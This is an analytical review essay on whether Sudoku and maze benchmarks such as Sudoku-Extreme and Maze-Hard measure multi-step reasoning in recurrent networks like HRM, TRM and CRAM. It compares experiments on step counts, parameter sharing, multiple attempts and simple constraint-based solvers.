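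Researchers who use loop-free mazes also rate them in other ways. *The Confidence Shortcut* rates a maze by its longest corridor, the longest stretch of the solution without a junction. *MazeEval* (2025), a test of language models, records each maze's size and path length and also counts its junctions, because a solver can take a wrong turn there. These two ratings can conflict, since adding a junction in the middle of a corridor raises the junction count but shortens the corridor. *MindTopo* (2026), a test of models that read images, uses long, winding routes for its hard mazes, as Wang and colleagues do.

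### Filtering by search effort

Gupta and Li (2024), in *A Training Data Recipe to Accelerate A\* Search with Large Language Models*, rate mazes by how much searching A* does to solve them. They start with a loop-free maze and draw random starts and goals until the shortest path is long enough (over 30 moves on a 30×30 maze) and A* examines more than 3.5 cells per move on that path. If ten draws fail, they generate a new maze. To create extra routes, they remove some of the walls between the cells closer to the start and the cells closer to the goal.

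A high ratio means that heading directly toward the goal makes A* search many cells that are not on the path. Gupta and Li wanted such mazes because they were training language models to estimate distances better than A* does, and a better estimate helps most when the standard one leads to a lot of unnecessary searching. Breadth-first search doesn't estimate distances, so their filter would make little sense for Wang and colleagues' purpose.

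The two filters would often give different results for the same maze. For a 111-move path to pass Gupta and Li's filter, A* would have to examine at least 389 cells. Mazes in Maze-Hard have between 450 and 630 open cells, so that would be between 62% and 86% of them, and many of the mazes might not qualify. A maze with a 40-move path that makes A* examine 150 cells has a ratio of 3.75, which passes Gupta and Li's filter, but its path is far below the 110-move cutoff.

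The disagreement is greatest for a maze that is one long corridor. For example, a 30×30 grid could have every second row open from end to end, with a single gap joining each open row to the next, alternately at the right and the left. This maze has 48% walls, and its only route has 463 moves, more than four times the minimum for Maze-Hard. By path length it is extremely hard. But it has no junctions, and A* examines only cells on the path, so the maze has the lowest possible ratio. Dead-end filling would remove nothing, and a network could solve the maze by marking every open cell.

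## The case that these puzzles measure multi-step reasoning

Researchers who treat Sudoku and mazes as tests of multi-step reasoning change the number of steps a network may take and compare the scores. If a network solves no puzzles in one step and most of them in 32, they argue, the puzzles require extended computation, and a network that scores well must be carrying it out. This evidence is more direct than a difficulty rating, which doesn't prove that a puzzle requires a long computation. Even a maze with a 463-move path can be solved by a rule as simple as marking every open cell.

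### One step against many

The argument goes back to Palm and colleagues, who wanted to show that their recurrent network could handle long chains of dependent steps. They started from Royle's list of 17-clue puzzles, added 0 to 17 digits from each puzzle's solution, and relabelled the digits at random. This gave 216,000 puzzles spread evenly from 17 to 34 clues.

The one-step version of the network solved none of these puzzles. After the 32 steps used in training, the network solved 94.1% of those with 17 clues, and after 64 steps it solved slightly more. A one-step design with 4.7 times as many parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training) also solved none, so the larger size did not make up for the missing steps.

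The improvement beyond 32 steps depended on the training method. Palm and colleagues compared the network's answer with the solution after every step, which rewards reaching the solution and staying there. When they compared only the answer from the last step, the network was harder to train, performed worse and did not learn a procedure that settles on an answer.

Palm and colleagues also ran another learned message-passing method for 32 steps, and it solved no 17-clue puzzles, so repetition alone was not enough. A version of loopy belief propagation adapted to Sudoku, a hand-designed method in which cells repeatedly exchange probabilities for their digits, solved 92.5%. The recurrent network had therefore learned a procedure about as good as a known iterative algorithm. Since most 17-clue puzzles need little or no guessing, the network's score is evidence of long propagation but only weak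 evidence of search.

Palm and colleagues also built a test, Pretty-CLEVR, in which they could set the number of steps a question required. Each scene has eight coloured shapes, and a question asks which shape lies a given number of jumps from a starting shape, where each jump goes to the nearest shape not yet visited. A one-step network could answer questions with zero or one jump, but its accuracy dropped sharply on questions with more. A network trained for four steps generally did well when it took at least as many steps as there were jumps.

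Questions with six or seven jumps were easier than those with four or five, which Palm and colleagues attribute to accidental patterns in the data. With eight shapes, for example, seven jumps always end on the last shape left, which a network may be able to identify without following the route. So a network can sometimes find a shortcut even in a test built to require a fixed number of steps.

### HRM's two speeds

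Wang and colleagues used the argument to criticize Transformers in general. A standard Transformer has a fixed number of layers, and they cite theoretical results that place such networks in AC⁰ and TC⁰, classes of problems that circuits can solve with a number of layers that doesn't grow with the size of the problem. They conclude that Transformers can't carry out complex algorithms in a single pass. Language models get around this by writing out intermediate steps, which Wang and colleagues call a crutch. They wanted a network that takes the steps internally.

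The theory applies to problems that can grow without limit, whereas a 9×9 Sudoku has a fixed size. A large enough shallow network could in principle solve every such puzzle, so the theory doesn't predict that Transformers will fail on Sudoku-Extreme. HRM also applies a fixed number of layers in these tests. The case that these puzzles measure multi-step reasoning therefore depends on experiments.

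HRM consists of two modules, each a four-layer Transformer. The low-level module updates its state $z_L$ at every step, and the high-level module updates its state $z_H$ only at the end of each cycle:

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L, z_H, x), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H, z_L)$$

Here $x$ is the encoded puzzle. Wang and colleagues chose two speeds because recurrent networks tend to settle too early at a fixed point, after which further steps change nothing. Each update of $z_H$ changes the conditions for the low-level module, so its state starts changing again.

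In the experiments, each HRM segment has two cycles, and each cycle has two low-level updates and one high-level update. Each update uses four layers, and HRM runs for up to 16 segments. Jolicoeur-Martineau calculates an effective depth of 4 × 3 × 2 × 16 = 384 layers, although the network has only eight distinct layers.

Training compares HRM's answer with the solution after each segment and immediately updates its parameters. The next segment continues from the state the last one reached. HRM also learns to estimate whether its current answer is correct, and training moves on to another puzzle when the estimate favours stopping. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau, HRM runs fewer than two segments per Sudoku on average in training but all 16 in testing.

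With this design, HRM solved 55.0% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme and 74.5% in Maze-Hard, while an eight-layer Transformer of the same size solved none in either set. Training on the full set of 3.8 million Sudokus raised the Transformer's score to 16.9%. With that training set, widening the Transformer did not help, and adding layers helped up to a point but left it far behind HRM.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) solved hard Sudokus almost perfectly when trained on the full training set. With 1,000 training examples, it failed on 45% of the test puzzles, although the abstract of *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* reports "nearly perfect performance" with that number.

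HRM also scored higher when it ran for more steps. Networks trained with a limit of eight segments solved more Sudokus when Wang and colleagues let them run for 16. Extra segments hardly helped on ARC-AGI, a test in which a solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Wang and colleagues explain that ARC-AGI solutions usually need only a few transformations. If so, the number of useful steps depends partly on the task, because the same network design benefits from long runs on Sudoku but not on ARC-AGI.

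The comparison with the eight-layer Transformer is weaker evidence. HRM applies 48 times as many layers to each puzzle, so its advantage could come from the extra computation, from repeating the same layers, or from running at two speeds.

### Equal amounts of computation

Huang and colleagues separated these explanations by training four networks on Sudoku-Extreme's 1,000 puzzles and their transformed copies. All four applied 42 layers to each puzzle but differed in how many of those layers were distinct.

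| Distinct layers | Times applied | Test Sudokus solved |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1 | 2.6% |
| 21 | 2 | 3.3% |
| 6 | 7 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 21 | 32.6% |

The network with 42 distinct layers has 105.6 million parameters, and the one with two has 5.03 million. All four networks solved more than 93% of their training puzzles, so the large one had the capacity to produce correct grids. It had memorized the training set without learning a procedure that works on new puzzles. Huang and colleagues tried three learning rates, which set how far each training update moves the parameters, but direct prediction still failed on new puzzles. Adding layers helped little, as networks with 4, 16 and 64 distinct layers solved 1.8%, 2.1% and 2.6% of new puzzles.

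This experiment is the strongest evidence that repetition matters, but it complicates the claim that depth does. All four networks in the table are equally deep. Reusing the same layers improved the score, probably because a Sudoku's rules are the same at every stage of a solution. A repeated layer can learn once how to remove a digit from a cell's peers, while a network with 42 distinct layers has to learn it separately in each one. Palm and colleagues had already built in the assumption that cells affect each other in the same way at every step.

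Greater depth helped once the layers were shared. Doubling the number of repetitions raised the score from 32.6% to 51.3%. A run 16 times as long reached only 51.8% when Huang and colleagues trained the network on its final answer alone. The same run reached 74.7% when they updated the parameters after every segment, as Wang and colleagues do. Adding a second speed raised this only to 76.5%, and a learned stopping rule brought it to 84.8%. Most of HRM's advantage over a Transformer therefore probably comes from repetition and from updating the parameters after each segment.

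Other experiments support this. Rodrigues and Kang trained two simpler recurrent Transformers in the same way as HRM, and these solved 51.4% and 48.4% of 500 Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles. A plain Transformer solved almost none, as did a GRU, an older kind of network that reads the cells one after another but goes through the puzzle only once.

Jolicoeur-Martineau's tests of TRM show how much training matters at a fixed depth. With 42 layers per segment, TRM solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme when trained by backpropagating through a whole cycle of updates, and 56.5% when trained through only the last update of each state, as HRM is. Depth predicts the score fairly well within one design, but not across designs. A TRM with 12 layers per segment solved 73.7%, while HRM, with 24, solved 55.0%.

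*What must be built in?* (2026), a study of small networks on 4×4 Sudokus, shows how memorization can inflate scores. In an early version, a recurrent network solved 91.3% of test puzzles and a single pass solved 55.4%. But puzzles with the same solution could appear in both training and test. On puzzles whose solutions were not in the training set, the recurrent network solved only 55.8%, so most of its lead had come from recalling solutions. Recall could affect any test on small puzzles, but it can hardly account for the scores on Sudoku-Extreme, because only 288 filled 4×4 grids exist and there are vastly more 9×9 grids.

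### More steps at test time

*Generative Recursive Reasoning* retrained three recurrent networks and ran them for different numbers of segments on Sudoku-Extreme. The looped Transformer repeats its layers but is trained only on its final answer. Each score is the average of three training runs.

| Network | 8 segments | 16 | 32 | 128 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped Transformer | 50.0% | 61.7% | 64.5% | 65.8% | 66.1% |
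| HRM | 50.4% | 56.8% | 60.2% | 63.8% | 65.4% |
| TRM | 79.3% | 83.6% | 86.6% | 90.4% | 92.1% |

HRM, TRM and the looped Transformer all kept improving well beyond the 16 segments that HRM and TRM use in training. If the networks were only recalling answers, it is hard to see why running them 20 times longer would help. But the gains shrink quickly, and HRM still failed about a third of the puzzles after 320 segments. Extra steps help only if training has produced a useful step to repeat, as shown by TRM at eight segments beating the looped Transformer at 320, which used 40 times as much computation.

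If these puzzles measure chains of dependent steps, those with longer chains should take a network longer to solve. Huang and colleagues found indirect evidence of this when they tested a learned stopping rule on 2,048 random puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme. With a limit of 1,024 segments, their network used 58.7 segments on average and solved 95.3%, compared with 96.1% when it always ran to the limit. Most puzzles needed few segments, and a small fraction needed very many.

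*Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) compares a network's steps with the work of a known algorithm. The average number of steps the network took to reach a solution rose from 2.8 to 19.6 as the Sudokus got harder. On puzzles that propagation alone can finish, the network's step count was in line with the number of rounds propagation takes.

*Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) gives a more precise test. It grades puzzles like those of Palm and colleagues by the length of their chains of deductions. In each round, a reference solver fills every cell that Norvig's two rules settle at that point. If they settle none, the solver is given one correct digit. The number of rounds is the puzzle's "chain depth", which, unlike a count of backtracks, reflects how the steps depend on each other.

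The paper tests two networks that settle on an answer over repeated sweeps. In the standard network, the correlation between a puzzle's chain depth and the sweep at which it was solved was 0.85, as one would expect if the network worked through the deductions in order. In the second network, which applies a smaller set of layers recursively, the correlation was only 0.32. The second network is a tenth of the size but was more accurate at every chain depth. Given a single view of each puzzle, it solved 45% of those with a depth of 15 or more, while the standard network solved 18%.

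The researchers could therefore infer much less about the length of the chain from the better network's solving time. That network might make several deductions in one sweep or reach solutions in some other way, so a high score doesn't imply that a network made the deductions one at a time.

The evidence from mazes is weaker. Huang and colleagues report that running their networks for more steps on Maze-Hard left scores unchanged or slightly lower. They attribute this to mazes that have several shortest paths but only one stored answer. They also built Maze-Unique, in which exactly one path joins start and goal. More steps did help there, and direct-prediction networks with 4, 16 and 64 layers all scored 0.0%. But a smaller version of HRM, which repeats its layers, scored only 0.3% on the same set. A score near zero can therefore mean either that a network runs too few steps or that it has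 not learned a useful step.

### Steps and parameters

*Generative Recursive Reasoning* presents GRAM, a recurrent network that adds random variation to its updates. With 10 million parameters, GRAM solved 86.6% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, while language models with up to 671 billion parameters scored 0%. The paper concludes that such puzzles test a different ability from the one general-purpose models gain by getting larger. How well the language models' scores support this conclusion depends on how the models were tested, but the argument does not rely on those scores.

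The comparison by Huang and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since a network with 21 times fewer parameters solved over 12 times as many puzzles. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* reports a similar result on the eight-queens puzzle, in which a network must complete a partly filled chessboard so that no two queens attack each other. An eight-layer Transformer with 27 million parameters solved 40.4% of the puzzles and a 32-layer one with 100 million solved 40.2%, while a looped Transformer with 7 million solved 68.1%.

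The pattern is weaker in networks that already take many steps. *Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) studies networks that fill in hidden cells over several rounds. The share of valid 9×9 Sudoku grids from a six-layer network rose from zero in one round to 65.2% in five and 95.8% in 40. At 40 rounds, a 30-layer version with five times the parameters reached 97.2%, while the six-layer network reached 98.0% when its layers were reused. These last differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so they are weak evidence that reuse beats size.

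These results show that extra parameters don't replace repeated steps in small networks trained on these puzzles, but not that this holds at any size or with any amount of data. Huang and colleagues used only 1,000 distinct puzzles, which a network with 105.6 million parameters can easily memorize. When Wang and colleagues trained on 3.8 million puzzles, their Transformer improved, but HRM improved more and came close to a perfect score. However, they did not match the amount of computation the two models used. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* also reports that large language models were well ahead of GRAM on ARC-AGI. If Sudoku-Extreme measures a separate ability, that ability is narrower than reasoning in general.

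### From computation to reasoning

The experiments show that networks solve far more hard Sudokus when they apply a learned step many times. Calling this multi-step reasoning requires two further assumptions.

The first claim is that the steps form a chain. A network that worked through the deductions in order would score higher with more time, but so would one that kept proposing complete grids until it found a correct one. The rising scores of HRM and TRM are compatible with both. The correlation of 0.85 with chain depth is evidence of a chain in one network.

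The second assumption is that a long computation of this kind is reasoning. Palm and colleagues use "relational reasoning" liberally, for any approach that works with objects and their interactions, and intend no direct parallel to formal logic. By that definition, both their network and loopy belief propagation reason. Wang and colleagues define reasoning as "devising and executing complex goal-oriented action sequences". Breadth-first search executes 111 dependent steps on a Maze-Hard puzzle, yet few people would say it reasons, because a programmer devised the procedure.

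A defender of the tests can answer that HRM had only puzzles and solutions, so training must have found a procedure. Norvig wrote the procedure into his program himself, and this difference is why HRM's result interested researchers who already had perfect Sudoku solvers. But training produced the procedure over many passes through puzzles of a single kind, and HRM then applies it to test puzzles. Experiments that vary the number of steps therefore measure how well a network executes a procedure. To measure whether it can devise one, researchers would have to give it a puzzle whose rules it had not trained on.

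## The case that high scores show only a solver for one puzzle

All the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme share the same rules, which can be written in full as a list of the 810 pairs of cells that must differ. The opposing view is that a high score shows only that training has found some form of this list and a way to search with it. The best evidence for this view is a group of small systems, most from 2026, that do little more than enforce constraints and still solve nearly every test puzzle.

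### From 55% to 99.999%

HRM solved 55.0% of Sudoku-Extreme in June 2025, and eleven months later another network solved 99.999%. Much of the gain came from making several attempts at each puzzle. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) reports that Dillon ran several networks on each puzzle and kept the answer of whichever stopped first. Huang and colleagues trained their Equilibrium Reasoner (EqR) from random starting states, with a little noise at each step, so that every run on a puzzle takes a different route. They kept the answer of the run whose internal state had settled most firmly.

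*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) gives its network, LDT, a list of the digits still possible in each cell, as a search program would keep. The network crosses out digits from this list. If the puzzle is still unsolved, the surrounding program picks an open cell at random, fills in the digit the network rates most likely, and runs the network again. When the network detects a contradiction, the program drops that attempt and starts a new one.

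In *Energy-Based Reasoners*, Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) trained a network (EBR) to assign each internal state a number, its energy, which is low when the state holds a good answer. EBR repeatedly changes the state in the direction that lowers the energy fastest, and stops when the energy's slope is close to zero. If it makes several attempts, it returns the one with the lowest energy.

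Two other systems from November 2026, the multiplier network of *The Lagrangian Brain* and CRAM, work by penalizing broken rules. CRAM is by Benjamin Hoover, Hugh Blayney and James Whittington of the British company Prefrontal. Its figures come from Antipov's (2026) news report, *Нейросеть из прошлого уничтожила судоку. Современному ИИ стало немного неловко*.

| Date | System | Puzzles solved | Attempts at each puzzle |
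|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | HRM | 55.0% | 1 |
| October 2025 | TRM | 87.4% | 1 |
| January 2026 | Dillon's networks | 97% | Several, keeping the first to stop |
| May 2026 | EqR | 86.4% | 1, with 16 segments |
| May 2026 | EqR | 99.8% | 128, with 64 segments each |
| May 2026 | LDT | 99.999% | Several in parallel, keeping the first solution |
| November 2026 | EBR | 99.4% | 1 |
| November 2026 | EBR | 99.9% | 5, keeping the lowest energy |
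| November 2026 | Multiplier network | 99.99% | 1, with up to 2 million cell updates |
| November 2026 | CRAM | 99.996% | 4, keeping the first to reach a threshold |

The rows are not strictly comparable. With one attempt of 16 segments, EqR solved slightly fewer puzzles than TRM. Running it for 64 segments raised the score to 93.0%, and making 128 attempts of that length raised it to 99.8%, with 512 times as much computation as the single 16-segment attempt. In a separate test on 2,048 puzzles, the same setup solved 97.9%.

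CRAM's score covers 412,786 puzzles, exactly 10,000 fewer than the full test set. The missing puzzles are probably the 10,000 sampled for a comparison with EBR.

Some published scores also depend on extra data or computation. Glass and colleagues retrained several networks on the same 1,000 puzzles, with the same limit on how many times each could apply its layers to a puzzle. A network called FPRM has a published score of 94.2%, but it may apply its layers up to 35,000 times to one puzzle, about 100 times that limit. Within the limit, it solved 71.1%. The Recursive Stem Model has a published score of 97.5% after training on all 3.8 million training puzzles, but it solved 20.5% when it trained on 1,000.

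A retrained TRM solved 88.3% of puzzles at its best point in training, but its score fell to 77.3% by the end because it increasingly memorized its training puzzles. A gap of a few percentage points between two rows of the table may therefore reflect when the researchers stopped training.

Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme no longer separates the best systems. LDT left about four puzzles unsolved and CRAM about 17, while the multiplier network ran out of time on 27. Researchers now compare the network size and computation needed to reach such scores. In *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, de Felice (2026) solved 99% of the puzzles with a network of 16,000 parameters, compared with HRM's 27 million. The smaller network trains in about ten minutes on one H100 graphics processor or nine hours on an ordinary processor. Chen and colleagues report that EBR matches EqR's accuracy with up to 345 times less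 computation, and CRAM needs about 282 times less than EBR.

### CRAM and the energy of a grid

CRAM descends from networks that John Hopfield and David Tank proposed in the 1980s. A Hopfield network stores information as stable states and moves toward one of them when it receives incomplete data. Each step lowers an energy function until the network reaches a state where no small change lowers it further.

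For Sudoku, the simplest energy function counts broken rules:

$$E = \sum_{\text{peers } i,\,j} [\,d_i = d_j\,]$$

Here $d_i$ is the digit in cell $i$, the sum runs over the 810 pairs of peers, and the bracket equals 1 if the two digits match and 0 otherwise. A 5 at H7 in Norvig's puzzle, for instance, would add 1 because row H already has a 5 at H1. A correct solution has energy 0, and every other full grid has a higher energy. A program solves the puzzle by finding a grid with energy 0 without changing the clues.

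CRAM learns its penalties instead of being given them. It trains on solved puzzles and learns which combinations occur. Given a new puzzle, it holds the clues fixed, starts the remaining cells at random, and changes them to lower the total penalty.

Such a search can get stuck on a grid that still breaks some rules but that any small change would make worse. CRAM therefore runs four searches from different random starts and stops as soon as one reaches a set threshold. On the hardest group of puzzles, the median amount of computation was 22 times that on the easiest.

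In the tests, CRAM sometimes ran out of attempts, but it never stopped on a wrong answer. This is probably because its energy function contains the rules of Sudoku. Each puzzle has only one solution, so a full grid that keeps the clues and breaks no rule must be correct.

Training CRAM took 42 milliseconds on an Nvidia H200 graphics processor, at least 1,000 times less than any of the seven networks it was compared with. CRAM reached 98% accuracy after seeing only 30 different puzzles, whereas EBR needed about 700. CRAM was given no information about rows, columns or boxes, yet after training it penalized equal digits in exactly the 810 pairs of cells where the rules forbid them. It also solved all 1,000 test mazes in Maze-Unique after 132 milliseconds of training.

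A short calculation makes the 30 puzzles less surprising. Each solved grid contains nine copies of each digit, so it has 324 pairs of cells with equal digits, and no rule can forbid the cells in any of those pairs from matching. Two cells that share no row, column or box match in one grid out of six if their boxes are in the same row or column of boxes, and in one out of nine otherwise.

A program could learn the rules by forbidding every pair of cells it had never seen hold the same digit. After 30 random solved grids, it would have the 810 true prohibitions and, on average, about 47 false ones. After 100 grids, it would almost certainly have no false ones. CRAM may learn in another way, but 1,000 solved puzzles contain far more information than a learner needs to work out the rules if it looks for forbidden pairs.

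When Hoover, Blayney and Whittington wrote the rules into CRAM by hand, it solved every test problem, sometimes with fewer operations than the trained version. Antipov concludes that high accuracy on such tests does not by itself prove that a model can reason in complex ways.

The paper acknowledges that its ratio of 1,000 overstates CRAM's advantage in training time, because CRAM was timed after its software had loaded and prepared itself, while the other networks were timed from a cold start. It also notes that CRAM's smaller number of arithmetic operations, 1.9 billion per puzzle against EBR's 540 billion at the same accuracy of 99.86%, doesn't translate directly into speed or electricity use. Its main caution is against carrying the results over to programming, mathematical proofs or problems where a system must discover new regularities itself, because Sudoku, mazes and the other puzzles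 tested all have a compact mathematical description.

### Penalties that grow

Hopfield (2006) had already applied these ideas to Sudoku, describing a network whose answers contain "implicit check-bits", features of the activity across its neurons that quickly reveal whether an answer is right. A fast but unreliable module can then be useful, because a larger process can run it repeatedly and recognize when it has succeeded. EqR, EBR and CRAM all work this way, as each makes several attempts and uses a signal from its own computation to choose among them or to stop.

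The multiplier network in *The Lagrangian Brain* deals with getting stuck by a different method. Its penalties grow for as long as a rule remains broken. Let $a$ stand for one candidate, such as "4 at H7". Its support is

$$\text{support}(a) = \sum_{\text{groups } G \text{ with } a} n_G \;-\; \sum_{\text{chosen } b} \left(f_{ab} + g_{ab}\right)$$

The first sum covers the groups that $a$ belongs to. There are 243 groups, one for each digit in each row, column and box, and each should contain exactly one chosen candidate. If row H has no 4, $n_G$ for that group rises, which makes the network more likely to choose a 4 in that row. If the row has two 4s, $n_G$ falls, which makes 4s there less likely. The second sum covers the candidates the network has currently chosen and adds a penalty for each one that conflicts with $a$. The penalty has a fixed part $f_{ab}$, learned by counting pairs in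 solved grids, and a part $g_{ab}$ that grows each time the conflict recurs.

The network goes through the cells in order and gives each one the digit with the most support. It stops when ten sweeps of the grid have changed nothing and no penalty is rising. It uses no randomness, never backtracks and is not trained by gradual adjustment. If a clue is added that contradicts the others, the numbers for the groups with too many copies of a digit keep moving steadily, which identifies the rules in conflict.

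It solved all 1,000 puzzles in a sample, with a median of about 47,000 cell updates, or roughly 580 sweeps of the grid. That took about a tenth of a second on one processor core. The paper also tested versions of the network without some of its parts, along with min-conflicts, an established method that repeatedly changes a cell to reduce the number of broken rules.

| Version, all with the same rules | Puzzles solved |
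|---|---|
| Full network | 100% |
| Growing numbers for groups only | 91.8% |
| Growing penalties for pairs only | 62.5% |
| Min-conflicts | 37.0% |
| Random noise instead of growing penalties | 24.2% |
| No growing penalties | 0% |

A high score requires a good search as well as knowledge of the rules, and people designed the search in the multiplier network. This fits the narrow view that a high score reflects only a solver for one puzzle, but it also means that a network that learns its own search has done more than memorize forbidden pairs.

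The paper's maze solver learns even less. It sends a wave out from the goal one cell at a time, as in breadth-first search, and traces the path back. Training determines only whether the wave starts at the goal and which direction to prefer when two steps are equally good. This solver found a shortest path in every test maze in Maze-Hard. It found no path when the wave was replaced with the method that works for Sudoku, a list of local patterns that never occur in training solutions.

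*The Lagrangian Brain* gives 98.75% as the best Sudoku-Extreme score of a network trained by gradient descent, the usual method of gradually adjusting parameters. LDT and EqR had passed that figure six months earlier, so the multiplier network's advantage in accuracy is smaller than the paper suggests. The network still comes notably close to LDT for a method that doesn't use gradient descent.

### What the simple solvers prove

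CRAM and the multiplier network score high without general reasoning. CRAM works by lowering the total of a list of pairwise penalties, and it scores 99.996%, higher than HRM, TRM and EqR. Since a system that simple can score so high, a high score alone is not enough to show that any other system reasons in a broader sense.

The way the scores rose also supports the narrow view. LDT's designers gave it candidate lists and a routine for guessing and restarting, which are parts of a conventional search program. De Felice built the puzzle's graph of related cells into the network. Even EqR and TRM, which look general, connect the cells one way for Sudoku and another for mazes. If these networks were learning a general skill, their designers should not have to adapt them to each puzzle.

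But the counterexamples do not show how HRM or TRM solves a puzzle. Two systems can reach the same answers by different methods, just as a calculator and a pupil can both multiply correctly in different ways. To find out whether a particular network deduces, guesses or recalls, researchers have to examine that network.

### Why an easy test can still be informative

Defenders of these puzzles as tests can reply that difficulty depends on what a system starts with. Sudoku is easy for CRAM because CRAM's designers built it around penalties between pairs of cells, which suit the problem. A general network has to learn how to represent the rules and how to search, and it may learn neither. Huang and colleagues' 42-layer direct-prediction network, for example, memorized its 1,000 training puzzles, although they contain more than enough information to determine the rules.

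Seen this way, a score means little without an account of what the designers supplied.

| System | Supplied by the designers | Learned from puzzles | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAM | Penalties between cells, and the search | Which pairs to penalize | 99.996% |
| LDT | Candidate lists, guessing and restarts | Which digits to cross out, which to guess | 99.999% |
| de Felice's network | Which cells constrain each other | How cells should affect each other | 99% |
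| EBR | Moving downhill on an energy | The energy itself | 99.4% |
| TRM | Repeated layers and two states | How to update the states | 87.4% |

By this measure EBR's 99.4% is more impressive than CRAM's 99.996%. EBR's designers gave it neither the rules nor the relations between cells, and its energy function scores internal states that have no fixed meaning. They did supply the principle of moving toward lower energy. When Chen and colleagues let a version of EBR learn its updates directly instead and kept the rest of the training setup, accuracy on a single attempt fell from 98.96% to 60.05%.

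*What must be built in?* cites earlier evidence that a network learns an algorithm more easily when its structure matches the algorithm's steps. It also mentions SATNet, a 2019 network with a built-in logic solver that can learn Sudoku's rules from examples. Later work questioned whether SATNet could do this from images of puzzles, where it must first learn to recognize the digits, which suggests that its success also depended on a convenient form of input.

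Learning the rules from examples is also an achievement in itself. In one experiment, *The Lagrangian Brain* drops the counting step, and its network learns the prohibitions by alternating between two phases. In the first, the network generates grids freely and strengthens a penalty against every pattern it produces. In the second, it receives real solutions and weakens the penalties against the patterns they contain. Only patterns that the network produces and real grids never contain keep their penalties. After 60 rounds, all the grids it generated were valid, up from none at the start, and it had stored 98.6% of the 7,290 prohibitions.

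The credit this deserves depends on how many kinds of rule the learner could have found. The multiplier network looks for forbidden pairs and for groups that always contain exactly one chosen candidate, and all of Sudoku's rules take one of these forms. A learner that can also express sums or sequences would have many more wrong hypotheses to rule out, and 30 puzzles might not be enough. The reply therefore succeeds only in part. Sudoku-Extreme can show how well a general design learns a procedure for one puzzle, but a separate test is needed to show how broad that skill is.

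### Puzzles as controlled experiments

Many researchers need only a solver for one puzzle. They use the puzzles as biologists use fruit flies, because the puzzles take little compute, are well understood, and make it easy to change one thing at a time. Huang and colleagues call Sudoku and mazes "controlled" benchmarks, on which they can separate memorization from generalization. Chen and colleagues say it remains an open question whether their method works for larger models and more general problems.

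Glass and colleagues tested whether a network needs two internal states, as TRM has. They built a network with a single state and gave it the same data, number of parameters and amount of computation as TRM. Each part of the state averages the network's recent outputs over a different span of time, and the network reads its answer from the slowly changing parts.

This network solved 91.2% of the test puzzles at the end of training. Without the averaging, it solved 99.3% of its training puzzles but only 55.0% of the test puzzles. The result identifies a cause of memorization, which is useful whether or not solving a Sudoku counts as reasoning.

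A saturated test doesn't suit this purpose because it leaves no room for scores to differ. Researchers can restore some of that room by limiting the examples, parameters or computation a solver can use. Glass and colleagues allow one attempt per puzzle. CRAM and EBR have nearly equal final scores, but CRAM used 30 puzzles and EBR used 700.

Huang and colleagues also test on mazes, using a network with one distinct layer for Maze-Unique instead of the two they use for Sudoku. HRM solved 0.3% of the mazes, TRM 44.9%, and EqR, with its 128 attempts, 93.0%. Their training changes, random starting states and added noise, had a much larger effect on the mazes than on Sudoku. With a single attempt, these changes raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 84.8% to 86.4%, a gain that could be due to chance, and on Maze-Unique from 44.9% to 82.2%.

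## Is a puzzle that is hard for a search program hard for a network?

Hardest-instance filtering assumes that a puzzle that is hard for a search program is also hard for a neural network. For Sudoku, this is roughly true when comparing easy collections with hard ones. Within a hard collection, however, the number of times the program backtracks barely predicts which puzzles a network will solve.

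### Backtrack ratings and accuracy

On easy to fairly hard puzzles, two networks did worse as the ratings rose. tchauffi's network did far better on puzzles rated 2 or less than on those rated 10 or more. *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (2024) tested a network that writes its solution piece by piece, as a language model does. The puzzles came from a Kaggle collection rated by the average number of guesses a solver made. The network solved almost all the puzzles with the lowest ratings and about half of those rated 3 to 3.5. Letting it keep several partial answers at once helped most on the highest-rated puzzles.

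Huang and colleagues plotted a network's accuracy against the backtrack ratings in Sudoku-Extreme. The network solved some extremely hard puzzles and failed some easier ones, so they conclude that the ratings do not fully predict success. The plot alone is weak evidence, because any imperfect rating would produce some exceptions of both kinds.

A network's overall score sets a minimum on the share of highly rated puzzles it solved. About 64% of the test puzzles have ratings of 10 or more, judging by tchauffi's figures. With a single attempt of 16 segments, EqR solved 86.4% of the whole test set. Even if it solved every puzzle rated below 10, it must have solved at least about 79% of the others.

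In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the link between rating and success directly. They took 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles, all from the 2019 forum list and rated 2 to 140, and ran two trained versions of TRM on them for 512 segments instead of the usual 16. The version with a flexible exchange of information between cells solved 59.2% of the puzzles within 16 segments and 87.5% within 512. The table sorts the puzzles by how that version did on them.

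| Outcome | Puzzles | Median backtrack rating |
|---|---|---|
| Solved within 16 segments | 592 | 27 |
| Solved in segments 17 to 512 | 283 | 24 |
| Not solved in 512 segments | 125 | 20 |

The puzzles the network failed to solve had lower ratings, on the whole, than those it solved quickly. Among the solved puzzles, the rank correlation between the rating and the number of segments was −0.10, so the network tended to solve higher-rated puzzles slightly sooner. Krishna and colleagues divided the puzzles into five groups by rating, and the network failed on 11.2%, 20.0%, 16.7%, 6.6% and 7.5% of the puzzles in each group, from the lowest-rated to the highest.

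The version of TRM with fixed connections solved 91.9% of the puzzles within 512 segments. Like the other network, it solved higher-rated puzzles slightly sooner. A puzzle's rating had no measurable link with whether this version solved it. Both networks are versions of TRM, so different puzzles might be hard for a different design.

### Ratings and the amount of computation

When a solver gets nearly every puzzle right, differences in difficulty can appear only in how long it takes. CRAM's median computation was 22 times greater on the hardest group of puzzles than on the easiest, according to Antipov. The network in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* took about seven times as many steps on its hardest Sudokus as on its easiest.

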